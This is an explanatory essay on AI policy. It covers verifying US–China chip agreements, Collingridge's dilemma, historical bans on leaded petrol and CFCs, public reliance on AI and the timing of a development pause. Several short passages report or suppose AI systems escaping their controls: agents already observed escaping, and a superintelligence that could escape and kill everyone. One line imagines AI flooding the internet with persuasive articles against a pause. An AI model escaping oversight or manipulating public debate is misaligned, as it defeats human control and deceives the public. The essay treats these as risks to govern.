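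By the end of this process, each side should be able to account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. Plan A also gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. Each country's newest computers would be in places the other could reach, so a government that broke the agreement could lose the advantage it was trying to gain.

The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and hides 150,000 of them. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the hidden chips could carry out about 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, five times the amount at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would start to apply. But they would also draw roughly 200 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 homes, which is hard to conceal. Plan A considers a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail.

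### Better algorithms and smaller computers

A chip count becomes less informative as researchers learn to do more with each chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the hidden 1.5% could do as much after four years as the country's entire stock could at the start. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the proposal, says the plan assumes that untrackable computing power won't be feasible for about ten years. The halving would have to slow to about once every 20 months to keep the hidden chips from matching the original stock within those ten years.

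A slowdown in training should make such discoveries rarer, but some machine-learning engineers say they already have more ideas than they have the computers to test, and would use a pause to make training more efficient. Small models that run on a single graphics card now rival the best models of about a year earlier. Plan A would also make AI research public to stop companies from hiding breakthroughs, but a cheating government could then read about every improvement.

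How much this matters depends on what people fear. In the example, the monitored data centers would still have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden one and would benefit from the same discoveries, so a secret project would struggle to gain a military lead. But if any system above some fixed level of ability could escape and kill everyone, better systems elsewhere would make no difference. Chip tracking therefore addresses fear of a rival fairly well for about as long as chips remain scarce, but it mainly delays the danger of extinction unless governments also restrict the research.

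Some people would go further and have both countries destroy existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. Inspectors could confirm that a factory is gone more easily than that a chip is gone. But both governments would have to give up a huge industry, while Plan A lets AI keep improving and predicts very rapid economic growth.

### Who stays ahead

Even with perfect inspection, the two governments would still have to bargain over their relative positions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and its companies time to catch up, and that Washington would reject the plan for those same reasons. Beijing would see an agreement that kept a decisive American lead as containment. The Baruch Plan had the same problem, because it would have stopped the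 Soviet nuclear programme while the United States still had its bombs and knew how to make more.

This is the most serious objection to Plan A, because monitoring equipment cannot resolve it. The INF Treaty suggests that a government will sometimes accept unequal terms, but Gorbachev gave up missiles that added little to Soviet security. An American president would be giving up a lead he believes is decisive. Trump said after returning from Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

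### When fear of a rival leads to racing

Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen show how the same fear can support both a shared limit and a race. He welcomed a shared limit on military AI, then called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the earlier payoff example, a frightened side still raced if it expected the other to race. Foreign threats likewise pushed the tsar to build railways that he thought might bring revolution.

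Whether fear restrains rival governments depends heavily on whether they think a superintelligence can be controlled. Leaders who expect to control one will want to build it first, while those who think nobody could control it would see nothing to gain by winning the race. If a laboratory plainly lost control of its own system, that could therefore encourage restraint in both countries. An AI attack that appeared to come from the other country would probably encourage racing, even if it was also an accident.

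Verification also has to detect a secret project before it produces a decisive advantage. Suppose inspectors would need three months to discover one. If the project needed two years to produce that advantage, the other side could wait for proof before responding. If it needed only two months, the proof would come too late, and a cautious government would want to keep racing as insurance. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the time a project needs, so verification becomes less reassuring the longer governments wait to start it.

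The size of the AI gap between the United States and China could make cooperation easier or harder. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him more willing to talk, while McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country with a large lead can slow down with less risk but may see no need to, and a country that is behind will suspect that any slowdown is meant to keep it there.

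For now, American policy treats China mainly as a rival to hold back. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures over the Commerce Department's November chip controls. Such controls limit the number of advanced chips in China, which would make them easier to count. They also push China to make its own chips, and American auditors would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, both governments still have some years in which they could trust a chip count fairly easily.

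## Acting before the benefits are felt

Many advocates of restraint want laws soon, arguing that a technology is easiest to restrict before people, companies and governments depend on it. Once people enjoy benefits they would notice losing, they have a reason to defend the technology. Biologists paused recombinant DNA work, and governments banned human cloning, before either had any customers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

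The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's own example was the car, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. People now know about these harms, but they have built suburbs, roads and jobs around driving. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others.

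People also resist giving up what they have. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it. Other students, who could take either a mug or cash, valued the mug at about $3. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, so the difference came from thinking of the mug as already theirs. Psychologists call this loss aversion. Researchers still argue about how general it is, but it would explain why a voter might be angry about losing an AI tutor even if she wouldn't miss one she never had.

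Suppose that society would lose 10 units of welfare by restricting a technology now, and 40 by restricting it in five years, once people depend on it. By then everyone will know whether it is harmful. If it is, it will also have done 60 units of damage. Society would therefore lose 100 units by waiting if the technology is harmful and none if it isn't, so a government should act now if the chance of harm is above 10%. If the technology did no damage during the five years, the threshold would be 25%.

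### Technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought nobody could predict the effects of new technologies well enough to know which ones governments should ban early. He instead advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the features he thought made this difficult: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

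Frontier AI has most of these features. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Collingridge also described energy planners who built power stations in case demand grew. Consumers used more electricity because it was available, and the planners concluded that they had been right to build. Companies that build data centers for expected demand could make the same mistake.

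A chatbot meets Collingridge's standard fairly well, because its developer can retrain or withdraw it, provided people haven't already downloaded copies. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would fail it completely, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake of building it.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires the foresight Collingridge thought impossible. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and serious the mistakes will be. Croy adds that when a goal is urgent, such as a cure for AIDS, people may reasonably accept less control.

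His own solution is that predictability is a matter of degree. Nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do, but by 1990 people could predict a good deal about electric cars. AI in 2026 is somewhere in between. Developers have watched agents escape their controls, which gives some indication of what more capable agents might do, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

### Unproven harms and unlimited promises

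A drawback of acting before anyone has felt a technology's benefits is that hardly anyone has felt its harms either, so campaigners have to rely on fear of something that hasn't happened. Casper and colleagues recount that members of Congress from California opposed the state's SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Promised gains are just as hard to check, so a company can make them sound as large as it likes. In the example, suppose people hope the technology will cure most diseases, so the estimated loss from restricting it now rises from 10 to 50, and nothing else changes. The government should then restrict it now only if it thinks harm is at least 50% likely. Campaigners can reply by raising their estimate of the damage, and neither side can prove its figure. Once people have used a technology for a few years,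 they can compare it with what its makers promised.

Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to start by requiring companies to look for risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI, but they see it as a reason to hurry with rules on how developers work. Food law similarly bans some ingredients and also requires nutrition labels. Companies may fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded legislators that stricter ones were necessary.

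### Leaded petrol

Governments banned leaded petrol and CFCs, a group of industrial gases, after decades of wide use. These bans are the best evidence against the claim that restraint has to come early.

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale the next year. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how close leaded petrol came to an early ban. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a New Jersey plant that processed the compound died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel. In 1925 its producers stopped making it for more than nine months.

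Production of leaded petrol resumed in 1926, after a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting it. This should have been an easy time to stop it, since hardly anyone depended on the fuel yet and newspapers had reported the deaths day after day. But the victims had handled the concentrated compound, and nobody could point to a driver or child who had been poisoned by exhaust fumes. General Motors had also paid for a government study of the fumes, which found no danger to the public. The contract for that study later gave the company selling the additive a veto over publication.

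Executives also claimed that no alternative existed, but this was false, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*. General Motors' own researchers had tested one alternative, petrol blended with alcohol.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use" before anyone recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) notes that his prediction had come true by 1950. Until the 1940s, scientists couldn't measure small enough amounts of lead to study its effects properly.

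In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting lead in petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it in public.

Catalytic converters, a different technology, did more to remove lead from petrol. New American cars began to carry them in 1975 to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. As evidence of harm to children grew, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a rapid reduction in lead from January 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed ten years later. Drivers gave up very little because they could still drive. The long delay was disastrous, however. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths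 worldwide to the lead.

### CFCs

Midgley also helped develop CFCs, which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet detected the damage, and manufacturers disputed the science. But many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the government banned most of them in 1978. Companies could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps.

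Refrigerators were harder to change, and CFCs remained in them. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They tightened the limits as substitutes became available, and rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

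| Case | Use at the time | Harm people could see | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Just beginning | Dead workers, but no injured drivers | Available, but the industry denied it | A short pause, then decades of use |
| Leaded petrol, 1970s and 1980s | Nearly universal | Lead in children's blood | Unleaded petrol | Phase-out |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | Wide | None, only a prediction | Cheap and ready | American ban |
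| CFC refrigerants, 1987 | Wide | Ozone loss over Antarctica | In development | Worldwide phase-out |

Governments allowed leaded petrol when few people used it and banned it when nearly everyone did. The American government banned CFC sprays before anyone had seen the harm. In these cases, a good substitute seems to have mattered more than timing or visible harm, because people could go on driving and keeping food cold. Four cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that governments can restrict a technology even after it is widely used. Waiting can still do harm, since a lasting ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would have prevented decades of poisoning.

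### How much people depend on AI

Many Americans now use AI, but fewer seem to depend on it. In a Pew survey described in Futurism's *Polls* (2026), 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and a quarter used them daily. The most common uses are probably easy to replace. In a Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic and 28% to write something, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in early March 2026, 47% of voters found AI useful in their daily lives, but only 12% found it very useful and 29% found it not useful at all.

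People judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October 2026 ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally, The Pulse of NH reports. The figures total 107%, so at least 7% of respondents hold both views. These are compatible, since a student can find AI helpful for her own essays and still think it is harming her school.

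This gap between personal and social judgments existed a year earlier. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 50% of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society.

The approval is weak, though. In the October poll, only 3% called AI extremely good for them, while 15% called it extremely bad. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports on an April poll that let voters answer that AI made no difference to their personal lives. In that poll, 43% chose that answer, 30% said AI hurt them, and 26% said it helped. Birnbaum reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before.

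Opinion of AI has so far become more negative as its use has spread. Wider use should have made AI more popular if people who feel its benefits come to defend it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 40% of adults believed AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% the year before. People who use AI do think better of it, though they may have liked it already. In March, 62% of those who had seen others use it but never tried it themselves expected it to harm society, compared with 47% of all adults, according to YouGov (2026).

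The American economy may already depend on AI more than AI's users do. The $650 billion of planned spending on AI comes to about $2,400 for every American adult, in a year when few voters found AI very useful. Birnbaum calls AI an engine of American economic growth. If a law stopped much of the spending, growth would probably slow and tax receipts would fall.

### What a pause would take from users

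A pause on future systems would let people keep the chatbots they use today, and current models could do some of what future ones would have done. Limits on systems already in use would be much harder to defend, because a teacher or programmer might have to give up a tool she uses every morning.

But people also care about promised gains. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States needed it to stay competitive. A pause would delay those gains, even though it would leave all current products alone.

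Whether a ban affects only future systems also depends on how quickly the legislature acts. Suppose a bill forbids models above a fixed capability level that no product has reached. If the bill takes two years to pass, millions of people may by then be using models above that level, and they would lose access to them. The sponsors could avoid this by setting the limit at the most capable model on sale when the law takes effect, but that would reward companies for rushing to release models before the deadline.

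Delaying the release of new models has almost the opposite effect of pausing development. Customers lose a product they were expecting, while the company can keep using the model to build its successor. Outside researchers also lose the chance to examine the model.

### Investors, builders and patients

A pause would still hurt some people immediately. Investors can benefit from a future technology before it exists, because share prices rise in expectation of it. Someone whose retirement savings have grown with AI shares would notice if a pause shrank those savings. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is in the AI trade, so many voters are probably in this position, whether or not they have used a chatbot.

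Regions that are building data centers could lose construction jobs, and local governments could lose tax revenue they were counting on. The size of these losses would depend on whether companies still wanted the buildings to run existing models. Many people living nearby might be pleased, since 72% of Americans in the October poll opposed a new data center in their own community, including 78% of people in rural areas. Elected officials might still defend the projects, because builders who lost their jobs would know which law was responsible.

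The timing argument leaves out people who will fight hard for a benefit they haven't felt yet. Someone with a fatal illness may care more about a possible cure from future AI than about any product she owns. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Few of them had benefited from those drugs. The agency later made the drugs easier to get.

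Legislators could reduce this conflict by exempting AI with narrow medical uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. That wouldn't satisfy patients who think only a much more general system will find a cure in time. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, and 43% expected more good than harm.

### Pausing now or later

Even people who agree that developers should pause at some point disagree about when. Some want to wait because more advanced models would make safety research during the pause more useful, or because they don't think present models are dangerous enough to justify one. Others worry that pausing early would use up the public's patience. If voters and companies will tolerate only six months of pause in total, using them in 2027 might make it impossible to pause for a far more dangerous model in 2029.

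The idea of a limited supply makes most sense when one company or country pauses alone. A company that is three months ahead can stop for about three months before its competitors catch up, however patient the public is. If they all stop together, nobody loses a lead, and it isn't obvious why the pause could last only a few months.

Advocates of pausing as soon as possible think a first pause would make the next one easier. Officials would know how to monitor data centers, agencies would have trained staff, and people could no longer say a pause was impossible. They also argue that much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would demand more after seeing a government stop a powerful company. This fits psychological research showing that frightened people are more likely to act when they believe their action will work.

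The COVID-19 pandemic gives some support to both sides. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, which should help in another pandemic. But lockdowns became unpopular, and their opponents have had years to organise against the next ones. A training pause would probably cause much less resentment, because lockdowns kept people at home, while most people would hardly notice if a company stopped training a model.

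A stronger objection is that a pause followed by no disaster would discredit the next warning. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and the government ended the programme amid public criticism. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An AI pause has an extra problem, because the public would see no disaster whether the pause had prevented one or the danger had never existed.

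A later pause, like an early one, could be followed by no disaster. Waiting helps only if people see more convincing evidence of danger in the meantime, and that evidence might be a catastrophe. An early pause is most likely to discredit its supporters if they justify it by predicting disaster within months. They would risk less by presenting it as time to complete particular tests and safeguards, and by publishing the results afterward.

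An early pause can end badly. After a nine-month halt to leaded petrol, officials found no case for a ban, and the federal government didn't try to limit the lead for nearly fifty years. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 did better, because they used the time to agree on rules for resuming it.

An early pause by one country could also backfire if China caught up while present models were doing little harm. Opponents could then point to the lost lead as a concrete example of the damage a pause does. But campaigners who wait may face AI systems that can flood the internet with persuasive articles against a pause.

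Governments also can't pause AI development as soon as they decide to. They have to win support, write rules and negotiate with other countries, probably more than once, and the agreement might not take effect until a year or two after they sign it. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year delay.

Washington could act much faster at home by ordering its few frontier developers to stop and working out the details afterwards. This might achieve most of what a domestic pause needs, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time, and the order wouldn't bind China. So people who prefer a later pause still need governments to start negotiating and building ways to verify compliance several years before they expect to use them.
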